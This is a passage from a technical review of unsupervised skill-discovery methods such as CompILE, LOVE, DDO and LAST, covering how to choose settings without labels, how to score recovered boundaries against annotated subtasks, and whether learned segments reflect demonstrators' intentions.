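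Jiang and colleagues also chose the stopping point without labels, keeping the version of the model with the shortest code length in each run. Code lengths were comparable because the loss was limited. The same rule would be a poor way to choose among fixed weights, because a heavier penalty generally shortens the code even when it ruins the reconstruction.

But the 5 percent allowance is itself a setting, and how much extra loss it permits depends on the data. On the coloured frames the loss is about 2,850 nats, mostly from reconstructing pixels, so 5 percent is about 140 nats, while the whole sequence of skill codes takes only 6.3 nats. The allowance presumably worked because confusing two colours over several frames adds more than 140 nats to the loss.

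With actions instead of pixels, a 5 percent allowance can be far too strict. In the invented figures for the thirteen-step walk, step codes had a distortion of 3 nats, subtask codes 4 and a trajectory code 12. If we apply the limit to distortion alone, a 5 percent allowance permits up to 3.15 nats, which excludes the subtask codes and leaves one code per step. The allowance would have to be between 33 and 300 percent to select the subtask codes. If the uncompressed model predicts the actions almost perfectly, 5 percent of its loss is close to zero. This may be why Jiang and colleagues used a fixed limit of 0.05 on the loss in their grid world instead of the percentage.

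### Letting the number of options grow

The number of codes is a separate problem, and *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) offers a way to avoid setting it. The idea is to assume infinitely many options, most of them with negligible probability. A "stick-breaking" prior divides a total probability of 1 among them. It breaks off a random fraction $f_1$ for the first option, a fraction $f_2$ of the remainder for the second, and so on:

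$$\eta_k = f_k \prod_{l<k} (1 - f_l), \qquad f_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1, \gamma).$$

On average, each option takes a fraction $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the probability left by the options before it. With $\gamma = 1$, the first three options get average shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With $\gamma = 4$, they get 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13, so the probability is spread over more options. Training fits $\gamma$ along with the policies.

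A computer can't store infinitely many policies, so the model starts with a few and adds more. At regular intervals, it computes each option's usage, which is the share of recorded steps where that option's policy gives the action a higher probability than any other policy does. With $K$ options, it adds another if every usage is at least $\delta/K$, where $\delta$ is a constant below 1. Suppose $\delta = 0.5$ and three options have usages of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All are above the threshold of 0.17, so the model adds a fourth. If the usages then become 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, the fourth is below the new threshold of 0.125, so the model stops adding options.

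In preliminary experiments, the model sometimes got stuck using too few options. The researchers therefore added a bonus for using all the options equally within each demonstration and reduced its weight during training. The bonus has the opposite effect from minimizing LOVE's code length, which falls when a few codes are used most of the time.

The method worked well on the message-repeating task, which needs one option per possible message. In ten runs for each number of messages, the model ended with enough options and never more than one extra, which the growth rule is expected to leave. Without the bonus for using options equally, the results were significantly worse.

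The Atari experiments compared the growing model with the same model at a range of fixed values of $K$. Agents using the growing model's options matched the reward of the best fixed $K$ in every game except Asterix and Space Invaders. A growing version of CompILE did the same in every game except Alien and Chopper Command. In most cases, the number of options was also close to the smallest $K$ that gave the best reward. Growing the number of options saves many training runs, and all the experiments used the same bonus settings.

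The usage rule scores each step separately and doesn't take the boundaries into account. If a model has collapsed to one option per action, all those options may be in constant use and so pass the rule. A sensible number of options is therefore not evidence that the segments are sensible. The growing version of CompILE also keeps the rest of CompILE's structure, including the fixed $M$, which the option model in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* doesn't need.

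### First cuts from a language model

Searching over segmentations gets harder as recordings get longer. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* that, on long and difficult tasks, a model could put the whole demonstration into one segment even with LOVE's compression objective. Their method, LAST, narrows the search by using a language model to propose the initial segmentation.

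The language model receives the goal and the list of actions as text, without images. It divides the list into pieces of at most five actions and describes each piece. For the goal of putting a microwaved apple slice on a table, it might divide 44 actions into 13 pieces, with descriptions like "Navigate to kitchen step 1".

A second model then merges these pieces into skills but cannot split them. For the apple slice, this reduces the number of possible segmentations from $2^{43}$, about 8.8 trillion, to $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. The encoder uses the whole recording and the descriptions to decide which cuts to keep and which skill to assign. A separate network learns to make the same choices from past observations and actions alone, so an agent can use it on new tasks. A code-length term favours shorter descriptions of each demonstration, and a cap limits the number of skills in the library.

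The cuts from the language model mainly guard against segments that are too short. They can't prevent whole-trajectory collapse, because all 13 pieces can still be merged into one. The cap helps, since a small library can't hold a separate skill for every demonstration. But LAST's skill policy also receives the goal and all past observations, which may be enough to predict many actions without a skill code.

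Later training can't add a cut that the language model missed, such as one between "pick up the tree" and "step south towards the key". Fu and colleagues kept the pieces short because they didn't want to assume that the language model's segmentation was accurate. This makes missed cuts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

LAST learned new long tasks faster than the skill-learning methods that Fu and colleagues compared it with, both in BabyAI and in the household simulator ALFRED. It needs no labelled boundaries, but it uses people's ideas about subtasks, which the language model learned from text. It also needs actions that have names, such as "turn left", which the simulated ant's eight joint torques lack.

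### A procedure without labels

The following procedure combines the parts of these methods that need no annotations. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Measure what the codes are worth.** Train the model once without compression and once with a single constant code, and compare the losses on held-out demonstrations. If the difference is close to zero, the skill policy doesn't need the codes, and no penalty will produce useful segments.
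2. **Set the loss limit as a share of that difference.** Unlike a percentage of the total loss, this share doesn't change when the data contain a lot of pixel noise. If a constant code gave a distortion of 15 nats in the invented walk, the difference from step codes would be 12, and any allowance between 8 and 75 percent of it would select the subtask codes.
3. **Start with more codes than you expect to need, but far fewer than there are distinct demonstrations.** Compression can leave the extra codes unused. A library as large as the dataset would leave room for a code for each whole recording.
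4. **Try several allowances, with at least five random starts for each.** Plot the average segment length against the allowance and look for a range where it barely changes. Within that range, keep the run with the shortest code length among those that meet the loss limit.
5. **Compare the boundaries from different runs.** On Simple Colors, F1 varied by 0.27 between runs at $\lambda = 0.01$ and by only 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Runs with such different scores must have placed their boundaries differently, and a user could have noticed that without knowing the true ones.

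Agreement between runs isn't enough by itself, since runs that all cut at every step agree perfectly. Several other signs of a bad setting are visible without labels:

| What the user sees | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most segments have the minimum length | The penalty is too weak, or training is stuck in one-step collapse | Allow a larger loss, or restart |
| Each demonstration has one segment and nearly its own code | Whole-trajectory collapse | Use fewer codes, or restrict the skill policy |
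| Surplus boundaries gather at the end of the recording | $M$ is too high | Lower $M$ and check whether the other boundaries stay in place |
| Every demonstration uses the maximum number of segments | The limit may be deciding the count | Raise it and see whether the count rises too |
| Random codes leave the actions unchanged | The skill policy ignores the codes | Give the policy less information about the state or history |
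| Boundaries fall at the same time step in every recording | The codes may be tracking the clock | Shift the starting points of the recordings and retrain |

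## How closely do recovered boundaries match annotated subtasks?

Checks without labels can expose a bad segmentation, but only a comparison with annotations can show whether the boundaries match an annotator's idea of the subtasks. In short simulated tasks demonstrated by programs, the better skill-code models have recovered about three quarters or more of the true boundaries. CompILE does much worse on longer, messier recordings. The clearest measurement on human demonstrations is still DDO's, from 2017.

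### What the scores reward

Kipf and colleagues use two scores. Exact accuracy compares the boundaries in order:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{i=1}^{M-1} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat b_i = b_i\big],$$

where $\hat b_i$ is the encoder's most likely position for boundary $i$ and $b_i$ is the true position. F1 ignores the order and combines precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{predicted boundaries with a match}}{\text{all predicted boundaries}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true boundaries with a match}}{\text{all true boundaries}},$$

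$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Two boundaries match if they fall on the same step or, with a tolerance of $d$ steps, if they are at most $d$ steps apart.

The thirteen-step walk has true boundaries at steps 5 and 11, and a model can place a boundary at any of the twelve steps from 2 to 13. The last column of this table allows an error of one step:

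| Predicted boundaries | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, one step of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Every step | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Every third step (4, 7, 10, 13) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Two random steps (average) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Cutting at every step gives perfect recall but low precision, since only two of the twelve cuts are correct. The collapsed versions of DDO and VTA in LOVE's grid world show the same pattern.

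A tolerance makes sense when nobody can say exactly where a subtask ends, but its effect depends on how long the segments are. In the walk, half of all possible positions are within one step of a true boundary. With a tolerance of one step, cutting at every third step finds both boundaries, wherever the cuts start. Two random guesses score 0.47 on average with that tolerance, and would score 0.73 with a tolerance of two steps. In a recording ten times as long with the same number of boundaries, two random guesses would score only about 0.05 with a tolerance of one step.

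The scores also depend on the matching rule. In the table, several predictions can match the same true boundary. If each true boundary could match only one prediction, cutting at every step would still score 0.29 with the tolerance.

An F1 of 0.5 can therefore be close to chance on one task and far above it on another, so DDO's surgical test needed its random baseline.

It also helps to report several tolerances. *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026), which segments robot movements by their direction, gives F1 at tolerances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 seconds for 20 recordings. It reports the error in the number of segments separately. One competing method had the lowest count error but less stable boundaries, so a model can get the number of segments right and still put the boundaries in the wrong places.

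### CompILE on the simulated arm

In the reacher task, a hand-written controller turns the arm's two joints until its tip touches the current target, then moves on to the next. Kipf and colleagues trained CompILE on demonstrations with three targets. They tested it on 1,024 new environments with three or five targets, giving it the true number of segments each time.

Their baseline looks for surprising actions. It is a recurrent network that predicts each action from the history so far, with cuts at the steps where the recorded action had the lowest probability. The baseline also receives the true number of segments. The scores are averages over five runs, in percent, and "±1" means one step of tolerance:

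| | Three targets: accuracy | F1 | F1 ±1 | Five targets: accuracy | F1 | F1 ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising actions | 24.8 | 39.0 | 47.1 | 21.6 | 44.9 | 54.4 |
| CompILE | 62.0 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 41.7 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| CompILE, Gaussian codes | 45.2 | 59.3 | 68.8 | 28.7 | 56.4 | 63.8 |
| CompILE, codes supervised | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| CompILE, boundaries supervised | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

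CompILE clearly beats the baseline. Kipf and colleagues don't report a score for random guessing, but it would be low. In a 50-step recording with three targets, two randomly guessed boundaries would get an exact F1 of about 4 percent.

With five targets, CompILE's accuracy falls by 20 points but its F1 falls by only 5. Accuracy overstates the decline because it compares boundaries in order, as it did with surplus segments. Here the model predicts as many boundaries as there are true ones, so F1 is the share of true boundaries it finds, provided no two predictions coincide. By that measure, CompILE still finds about 69 percent of the boundaries in demonstrations longer than any it trained on.

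Allowing a tolerance of one step raises F1 by less than 5 points with either three or five targets, which means few of the method's errors are boundaries misplaced by a single step.

The two supervised versions help explain the errors. One was trained with the true boundaries, and the other with the true target of each segment but not its boundaries. Neither had labels during testing. Both exceeded 99 percent accuracy with three targets and 98 percent with five, so the encoder can evidently locate the boundaries.

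The observations also make this task fairly easy. They include a visibility flag for each target, and the current target's flag drops from 1 to 0 when the arm touches it. A rule that starts a new segment after each drop would be almost perfect. CompILE receives these flags with the rest of the state, but its objective doesn't single them out as important.

When supervised codes specify what each segment is for, the model finds where the segments begin and end. The unsupervised model's main difficulty therefore seems to be learning codes that represent targets, and this probably causes its boundary errors.

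Gaussian codes lower the accuracy from 62.0 to 45.2 percent and raise its standard deviation across runs from 4.5 to 13.8 points. With five runs each, the difference in mean accuracy is borderline significant (Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.05). A code of 32 numbers can describe more than one target, so the model may incur a smaller penalty for cutting in the wrong place. The switch to a single policy for all codes could also be responsible.

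### The grid world has an easy marker

Kipf and colleagues present their grid-world boundary scores only as charts. They report that CompILE reliably finds the correct boundaries with either three or five pick-up errands, again when given the true number. It also beats the surprising-actions baseline by a wide margin.

Every errand ends with a pick-up action, so here too a one-line rule, cutting after each pick-up, would get every boundary right. The same is true of the grid world where LOVE reached an F1 of 0.92. Discovering the marker without labels is still an achievement, since VTA and the modified DDO failed to find it on the same demonstrations as LOVE. But high scores on these tasks don't measure how well a model would do when no single action marks the end of a subtask.

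Subtasks that only require visiting an object come closer to that situation, because the agent's last move looks like any other. But accidental visits make the true boundaries less certain, and Kipf and colleagues found that these visits sometimes caused the termination policy to make errors.

In the pick-up tasks, the baseline found boundaries more consistently when demonstrations contained five pick-ups than when they contained three, even though it had trained only on three. Kipf and colleagues suspect that a fourth or fifth pick-up was harder for the network to predict simply because the training demonstrations never included one. If so, the higher score doesn't show that the baseline was better at recognizing subtasks.

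### CompILE in Craftax and Minecraft

In January 2026, *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* gave CompILE a much harder test, comparing it with HiSD and OMPN. HiSD, the paper's own method, assigns each video frame to a skill by its appearance and favours long runs of the same skill. It has no information bottleneck and doesn't use actions. OMPN is a policy network that learns a hierarchy of subtasks from actions.

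The researchers used two games in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. In Craftax, which shows the world from above, a planner produced 500 demonstrations for each task. In Minecraft, the researchers recorded 500 episodes of a pretrained agent that collects two stone blocks and often wanders on the way. Programs labelled the subtasks in both games using changes in the agent's inventory and its interactions with blocks. The researchers call these labels "ground truth" but stress that they reflect only one possible choice of subtasks.

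They measured overlap between segments instead of distances between boundaries. Intersection over union divides the number of steps two segments share by the number that belong to either one. In the thirteen-step walk, predicting boundaries at steps 5 and 12 gives an average overlap of 0.84, while predicting them at 5 and 8 gives 0.67. The exact boundary F1 is 0.5 in both cases. Overlap is better at distinguishing small errors from large ones, but a high overlap doesn't guarantee exact boundaries.

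The table shows the average overlap with the labelled skills in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals from five runs:

| Task | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, collect wood and stone | 63 ± 12 | 75 ± 12 | 76 ± 4 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe in a fixed order | 66 ± 15 | 30 ± 4 | 45 ± 18 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe in varying orders | 59 ± 2 | 27 ± 3 | 32 ± 7 |
| Craftax, mixed goals | 62 ± 10 | 49 ± 9 | 56 ± 8 |
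| Minecraft, 44 skills | 31 ± 2 | 14 ± 6 | 6 ± 3 |
| Minecraft, 14 groups of skills | 38 ± 5 | 14 ± 6 | 6 ± 1 |

CompILE does best on the simplest task, which has two skills and about 17 steps per demonstration. Its segment F1 there is 100 percent, but this metric only requires each predicted segment to overlap a true one by more than half. Each demonstration collects four items, at about four steps per item, so boundaries that were off by a single step could still give a perfect segment F1 while the exact boundary F1 could be very low.

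CompILE falls behind HiSD on longer tasks. The confidence intervals overlap for the fixed-order pickaxe and the mixed goals, but HiSD's lead is clear for the varying-order pickaxe and in Minecraft. CompILE also had more help, since it received the recorded actions, the true order of the subtasks and the number of segments, while HiSD received only the maximum number of skills.

In Minecraft, CompILE's overlap of 6 percent is good evidence that it doesn't work there without major changes, but little evidence about information penalties in general. Training CompILE there took so much computation that the researchers set its parameters by hand, whereas they ran an extensive automated search for HiSD. Recordings average 786 steps, and the researchers had to convert the keyboard and mouse inputs into 2,385 separate actions. The agent also has only a first-person view, so one frame doesn't show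 the whole state, and CompILE's policies have no memory.

These experiments also show that the choice of score can change which method ranks higher. On the 44 Minecraft skills, with labels matched separately in each episode, OMPN labels 54 percent of the frames correctly and HiSD 38 percent. But HiSD has the higher overlap, at 49 percent compared with 21 percent for OMPN. A few common activities, such as cutting wood, fill much of each recording, so a model can label many frames correctly while missing most of the rarer skills.

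Matching labels separately in each demonstration also hides inconsistent codes, because the same code can be matched to "collect wood" in one demonstration and "collect stone" in the next. On the mixed goals, requiring each code to keep the same meaning throughout the dataset lowers segment F1 from 81 to 39 percent for CompILE and from 81 to 47 percent for HiSD. So a model can find plausible segments in each demonstration without finding skills that it could reuse across demonstrations.

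### Recordings of people and robots

Demonstrations generated by programs are tidy, so tests on human recordings are especially valuable. DDO, for example, was tested on surgical recordings, but its score did not account for missed boundaries.

Two newer models share little with CompILE's bottleneck, but they show what researchers now offer as evidence. Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) introduced LOKI in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*. They tested it on 71 recordings of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, which they treat as human demonstrations. Each recording contains four subtasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. They also gave LOKI a weak label for each recording, indicating which of three subtask combinations it contained.

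LOKI first looks for changes between behaviour specific to one combination and behaviour shared by several. It then looks for spikes in reconstruction error within the stretches between those changes. Finally, it groups the resulting pieces by similarity and removes any boundary between neighbouring pieces in the same group. In charts of example recordings, the final boundaries line up well with the true subtasks, but Zhu and colleagues report no F1 or other boundary score.

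The final step also makes the results look more consistent than the model's detections. LOKI forces all recordings with the same weak label to have the same sequence of skills, and can add boundaries the model didn't detect. That works if everyone does the subtasks in the same order, but it would hide cases where a demonstrator went back to fix a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on the ends of LOKI's own segments to decide when to stop a skill. It was 93.7 percent accurate, allowing four time steps on either side. This mainly shows that the segment ends are recognisable, and doesn't measure how closely they match annotated subtasks.

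High accuracy is also easy to get when most steps aren't ends. If a 200-step recording has four ends, a classifier that never predicts a stop is right 98 percent of the time. In the Craftax experiments, a classifier for the ends of CompILE's skills was 93.5 percent accurate, but its F1 was only 36 percent. Zhu and colleagues' accuracy is hard to compare directly with these figures because they allow a tolerance, but accuracy alone is weak evidence here.

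*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (Kim, Pinto and Kim, 2026) provides less evidence about boundaries. Its model, HiLAM, learns from video without recorded actions. It first infers the motion between frames and then starts a new segment where consecutive motion features differ enough. A separate loss term controls the average segment length. One figure shows boundaries between moving towards a bowl, picking it up and putting it down, but the paper reports no score for agreement with annotations.

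HiLAM's results are success rates for a simulated robot. On long tasks, a policy that used HiLAM's skills succeeded 94 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for a policy without skills that the researchers pretrained on motions inferred from the same human videos. The skills may have helped a little, but we can't tell from a 3-point gain whether the boundaries fall in sensible places.

An earlier model is more relevant because it belongs to the same family as CompILE and VTA. Shankar and Gupta (2020), in *Learning Robot Skills with Temporal Variational Inference*, used three datasets of robot demonstrations. Their encoder infers boundaries and continuous codes from the whole recording, while a high-level policy, which serves as the prior, learns to predict the same choices from past steps. They say the entropy term in the objective also stops the encoder from giving every recording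 the same code.

*Learning Robot Skills with Temporal Variational Inference* concludes that the learned skills correspond closely to traditional manipulation skills. Shankar and Gupta illustrate this with visualisations and say their quantitative test measures success on downstream tasks. The visualisations can show whether a skill looks like reaching or grasping, but they don't measure how often its boundaries would match an annotator's.

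Boundaries in human recordings are clear enough to measure. *DexStitch* (2026) trained a classifier on 216 labelled recordings of people and tested it on 24 others. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on transitions and found 242 segments where the annotations had 241. Two general vision-language models, given the list of skills but no training examples, scored 0.41 and 0.18. Because the classifier learned from labels, its score isn't a fair target for a model trained without them, but the same kind of test could be used on a model with skill codes.

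### Comparing results across papers

The available evidence differs in who made the demonstrations, what the researchers measured and how much help the model had:

| Model | Source of demonstrations | Evidence of agreement | Number of segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | Surgeons | 72% of predicted boundaries had one expert boundary in a 300-millisecond window | Free |
| CompILE | Program | F1 of 74% on the arm with three targets | Supplied |
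| LOVE | Program | F1 of 92% in the grid world | Free, with a minimum length |
| Metacontroller | Simulated agents | Aligned switches, judged by hand | Free |
| LOKI | Kitchen recordings treated as human | Charts | Free, then one skill sequence per task |
| HiLAM | Human and robot video | One figure | Free, with a controlled average length |
| Shankar and Gupta | Robots | Visualisations | Free |

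LOVE's 92 percent doesn't show that it is better than CompILE, because the two scores come from different tasks and only LOVE had to find the number of segments itself. CompILE's score is an average over five runs, while Jiang and colleagues reported the LOVE run with the best code length out of three. LOVE also had an action that marked the end of every errand, and CompILE had a flag that marked every target.

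The same model can score very differently on different recordings. *RoboAtom* (2026) evaluates a model that labels skills in robot recordings. The model's segment F1 falls from 71.1 percent on short recordings to 17.3 percent on long ones, as the number of segments grows. This drop is larger than most of the differences between methods in this section. The size of a difference also depends on the metric. In *DexStitch*, the trained classifier led the vision-language models by about 30 percentage points in frame accuracy, but its segment F1 was two to three times theirs.

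Later papers that report results for "CompILE" don't always test the same model. In the Craftax and Minecraft experiments, researchers supplied the true order of subtasks, which the original CompILE doesn't require. The versions in the metacontroller and Atari comparisons also differed from the original. None of these studies repeated the 2019 boundary experiment, so a poor result in one of them isn't a failed replication of the 2019 scores.

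The safest comparisons are between methods in the same experiment, such as CompILE and the surprising-actions baseline on the arm. The surgical dataset would be a good place to start comparing the whole family, because it already has expert labels and a DDO score to compare with. Researchers could run CompILE, LOVE and the metacontroller on its recordings without supplying the number of segments, then report precision and recall at several tolerances.

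## Do the segments show what the demonstrator intended?

A high boundary score shows that a model cuts recordings where an annotator or a program would cut them. It doesn't show that each code stands for an annotated subtask, or that the demonstrator was thinking in those units. Zhu and colleagues describe LOKI's skills as "aligned with human conceptualizations of the task", but their evidence is a comparison with labelled subtasks and a plot of how similar the segments are, and they don't report asking the demonstrators anything.

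### Boundary, code and intention

There are three separate claims here, and each needs a different test:

| Claim | Test | CompILE in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is in the right place | Compare it with the step where the program moved to the next item on its list | Reliable for pick-ups, less certain for visits |
| The code names the right subtask | Run the code in new grids and record what the agent collects | Most codes track locations |
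| The demonstrator had that subtask in mind | Compare it with a record of the demonstrator's goals | The only such record is the program's task list |

The grid-world results show that a model can pass the first test and fail the second. The task list specifies types of object, such as "heart". Kipf and colleagues ran each of CompILE's skill policies in 1,000 random grids and mapped where it stopped. Each policy tended to stop in its own part of the grid, and the type of object there had only a slight effect. So code 4 may mark fetching a heart in one demonstration and fetching a key in the next, if the key is in the same part of the grid.

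LOVE has the same problem, despite its boundary F1 of 0.92. Jiang and colleagues counted the objects each skill picked up and found that every skill collected every type about equally often. The skills differed in their direction of travel. One specialised in objects above the agent, for example, while several others went in any direction.

Location codes are a reasonable solution to the problem these models face. If we divide the grid into ten equal regions, naming a region takes $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, the same as naming one of ten object types. If the region contains two objects, the code doesn't identify the target, but most of the route is the same for both. A policy that heads for a region also doesn't have to learn to recognise ten types of object, which probably makes it easier to train. Nothing in the objective favours the program's own vocabulary. When Kipf and colleagues supplied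 the true targets as codes on the simulated arm, the boundaries became almost perfect, so good boundaries and target codes are compatible, but the model can get most of the boundaries right without target codes.

The visit tasks show why the third claim is separate from the other two. Suppose a heart, a tree, a key and a star stand in a row in a corridor. The agent walks over all four and stops at the star, and we know that its list had three different items. The star must be the last item, but the first two could be heart and tree, heart and key, or tree and key. All three lists produce the same recording. If they are equally common, even a model that recognises every visit to a tree can't identify the right list more than a third of the time.

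"Intention" has a clear meaning in this example only because a program made the demonstration. The program stores a list, and the current item determines its next step. We have no such list for a person, who may have several goals at once, change their mind halfway or act from habit.

Minecraft recordings raise a similar difficulty. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* points out that walking towards wood looks the same as walking towards stone in first-person view, although the goals differ. An encoder given the whole recording can use what happened next, but that only shows where the walk ended. A player who set out for stone and stopped at a tree on the way could leave the same recording as a player who set out for wood.

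### What compression picks out

The main argument against inferring intentions from these segments is that the information penalty depends only on the recordings, so it favours codes for how the recordings differ. If two movements always occur together, a model can use less information by giving them one code, whatever the demonstrator intended.

Suppose that each demonstration contains three jobs, drawn independently and equally often from wiping a table, pressing a button and picking up a cup. Picking up the cup always consists of grasping it and then lifting it. With LOVE's code length, which is the number of segments times the entropy of the codes, we get:

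| Description | Average number of segments | Codes needed | Entropy per code | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping and lifting have separate codes | 4 | 4 | $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ | 5.55 nats |
| One code covers both | 3 | 3 | $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ | 3.30 nats |

The single code saves 2.25 nats per demonstration, or about 41 percent, but an annotator who labels grasping and lifting separately would count a missed boundary in every pick-up. If the prior predicted each code from the previous one, the two descriptions would have the same length, because a lift code that always follows a grasp code would add nothing to the message. There would still be no reason to prefer the annotator's version.

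Compression can also divide what a person treats as one task. Suppose a demonstrator fetches a cup from across the room, walking around the left side of a table half the time and the right side the other half. With one code for the whole task, a memoryless skill policy can't predict which way the person will turn, which adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of distortion. Separate codes for the two routes remove that distortion but add 0.69 nats to the code length. LOVE's penalty weight in the grid world was at most 0.05, and at that weight the extra code length adds only 0.03 to the loss. The loss is therefore lower with a code for each route, if enough codes are available, even though the demonstrator may simply have gone around whichever side was clear.

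This second problem doesn't arise in CompILE's demonstrations, because the program that made them chooses consistently between equally short routes. People are less consistent. Jiang and colleagues say that LOVE suits data with consistent structure across demonstrations, and leave open how to stop skills from overfitting to noisy or unhelpful behaviour in other data.

Not every segmentation method splits routes this way. HiSD groups video frames by appearance and doesn't have to predict actions. It put different approaches to the same object into one skill, for example when wood was collected from different directions.

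### Would better data solve the problem?

More varied demonstrations can remove the saving from merging codes, but they don't make separate codes shorter than merged ones. If people sometimes grasp the cup and then slide or turn it, a single code for grasping and lifting no longer covers every case. But if any of four movements can follow any other, all equally often, codes for pairs of movements give the same code length as separate codes, as they did for the coloured patterns. Grouping neighbouring codes into pairs never makes the message longer, because the entropy of a pair is at most the sum of the two separate entropies. Separate codes give a shorter message here only if something else rules out the sixteen pair codes, such as LOVE's limit of ten.

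To support this reply, researchers would have to train the same model on two datasets that differ only in whether lifting always follows grasping. The model should place a boundary between the two actions only when trained on the dataset where lifting doesn't always follow. Even then, the result would show that segments follow the variety in the data, as the argument above predicts. To learn about intentions, researchers would also have to vary the demonstrators' goals independently of their movements.

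*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes earlier work that measures how much each aspect of a task varies within and between demonstrations, infers the task's constraints from this variation, and places a boundary where the constraints change. For example, if a cup stays upright in every demonstration while its height varies, keeping it upright probably matters. Such constraints are more direct evidence of a demonstrator's aims than a short code is, although a habit that everyone shares would look like a constraint too.

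Kipf and colleagues suggest two other remedies but leave them to future work. The first is weak supervision, such as labelling the codes in a small part of the dataset. For this to work in the grid world, the "heart" code would have to lead to hearts in unlabelled demonstrations, even when the heart is somewhere new. The code would then mean what the labeller meant by it. It would reflect the demonstrator's goal only if the labeller was the demonstrator or knew the goal.

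LAST gets its weak labels from a language model instead. Fu and colleagues found the same five kinds of skill in all three of their training runs and named them by looking at the corresponding parts of the recordings. One skill, for example, is taking an object such as a potato out of an open sink. The repetition across runs is good evidence that the skills are stable, and the names show that people can make sense of them, but neither shows whether the demonstrator divided the task that way.

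The second remedy is to train on pairs of demonstrations that follow the same task list in different grids, and to require the same codes for both. This would directly penalize location codes. If objects are equally likely to be in any of ten regions, the heart is in the same region in both grids only one time in ten. For three errands, location codes would all match in about one pair in a thousand, while object codes would match every time. The result would be convincing if the codes also matched in a third grid that the model never trained on.

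Pairing demonstrations can't show how large the units should be. If the key follows the heart on every list, a single code for both errands also matches perfectly across grids. Pairing also requires knowing which demonstrations had the same list, which for human recordings means recording the goals too.

### Useful skills without a match

Researchers usually want skills that help an agent learn new tasks, and such skills may not need to match anyone's intentions. Kipf and colleagues tested CompILE's skills on new tasks by giving an agent ten of these skills along with the eight basic actions. Each skill the agent chose ran until the termination policy stopped it. The tasks had three or five errands, and the agent received a reward either for each errand or only at the end.

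With a single reward, the agent with CompILE's skills was the only one to learn the pick-up tasks. Picking up a wrong object ended the episode, so an agent that explored with basic actions almost never received a reward. Visit tasks were easier because a wrong visit did no harm, but the agent with only basic actions still failed on five of them. When every errand earned a reward, however, the agent with only basic actions learned in the fewest episodes. Good segments helped most where rewards were rare. The published learning curves come from one run, which Kipf and colleagues say was typical.

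These agents did well with location codes because they received the next item on the list separately. If the next item is a tree and the map shows a tree in the north-east, the agent can learn to choose the skill that goes there, even if the skill's code doesn't mean "tree". Success on new tasks is evidence that the skills are useful building blocks, but it doesn't show that the codes match the subtasks the demonstrator intended.

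Boundary scores are also an unreliable guide to usefulness. Jiang and colleagues tested skills from three models in their version of the grid world, with a minimum segment length of three steps during training:

| Skills | Boundary F1 | Three objects | Five objects, reward for each | Five objects, single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 0.92 | Learned quickly | Learned quickly | Best average return of 0.7 out of 1 |
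| DDO | 0.35 | About as fast as LOVE | Over eight times as many steps | 0 |
| VTA | 0.36 | No better than having no skills | Collected some objects, never all five | 0 |

DDO and VTA have almost the same F1, but only DDO's skills were useful. F1 measures only where a skill stops, so it doesn't reflect that DDO's skills head towards objects, which probably helped the agent explore.

DDO's poor stopping points mattered more with five objects. One reason may be that a disadvantage on each errand multiplies when an agent explores by chance. If one set of skills makes the agent half as likely to complete each errand, it is 1/8 as likely to complete three in a row and 1/32 as likely to complete five. The agent also had only 50 steps, regardless of the number of objects. If each errand takes five steps, the agent has 35 steps left for mistakes with three errands and 25 with five.

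Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 3D version with camera images. Each demonstration showed two objects being collected, while the new task required four and gave a single reward. With LOVE's skills, the agent earned nearly optimal returns. DDO's skills again moved the agent towards objects, and it made some progress but needed far more experience.

CompILE's skills in Craftax were also useful, although its segments overlapped with the labelled skills by less than half on both stone-pickaxe tasks. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* reports that an agent with these skills reached an average reward of about 0.7 out of 1 on a related task, crafting a wooden pickaxe, while an agent with only basic actions failed. HiSD's full hierarchy did better still, but the difference could come from its extra levels as well as its segments.

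### What people say about their subgoals

A limited search found no study that compares these models' segments with demonstrators' stated goals or with labels from several independent annotators. Experts labeled the video frames in the surgical dataset used to test DDO, but their labels aren't the surgeons' own reports of what they planned.

Recent robotics papers also rely on reviewers. For *I3L* (2026), annotators watched recorded episodes and marked where each subtask started and ended, using a fixed sequence of names for each task. The annotations in *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) include a subtask called "observe and memorize the color sequence". A reviewer can see the robot wait while the colours appear, but knows about the memorising only from the design of the task. The researchers check their labels automatically for gaps, overlaps and missing segments. These checks find badly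 formed labels, but two annotators could place every boundary differently and both pass.

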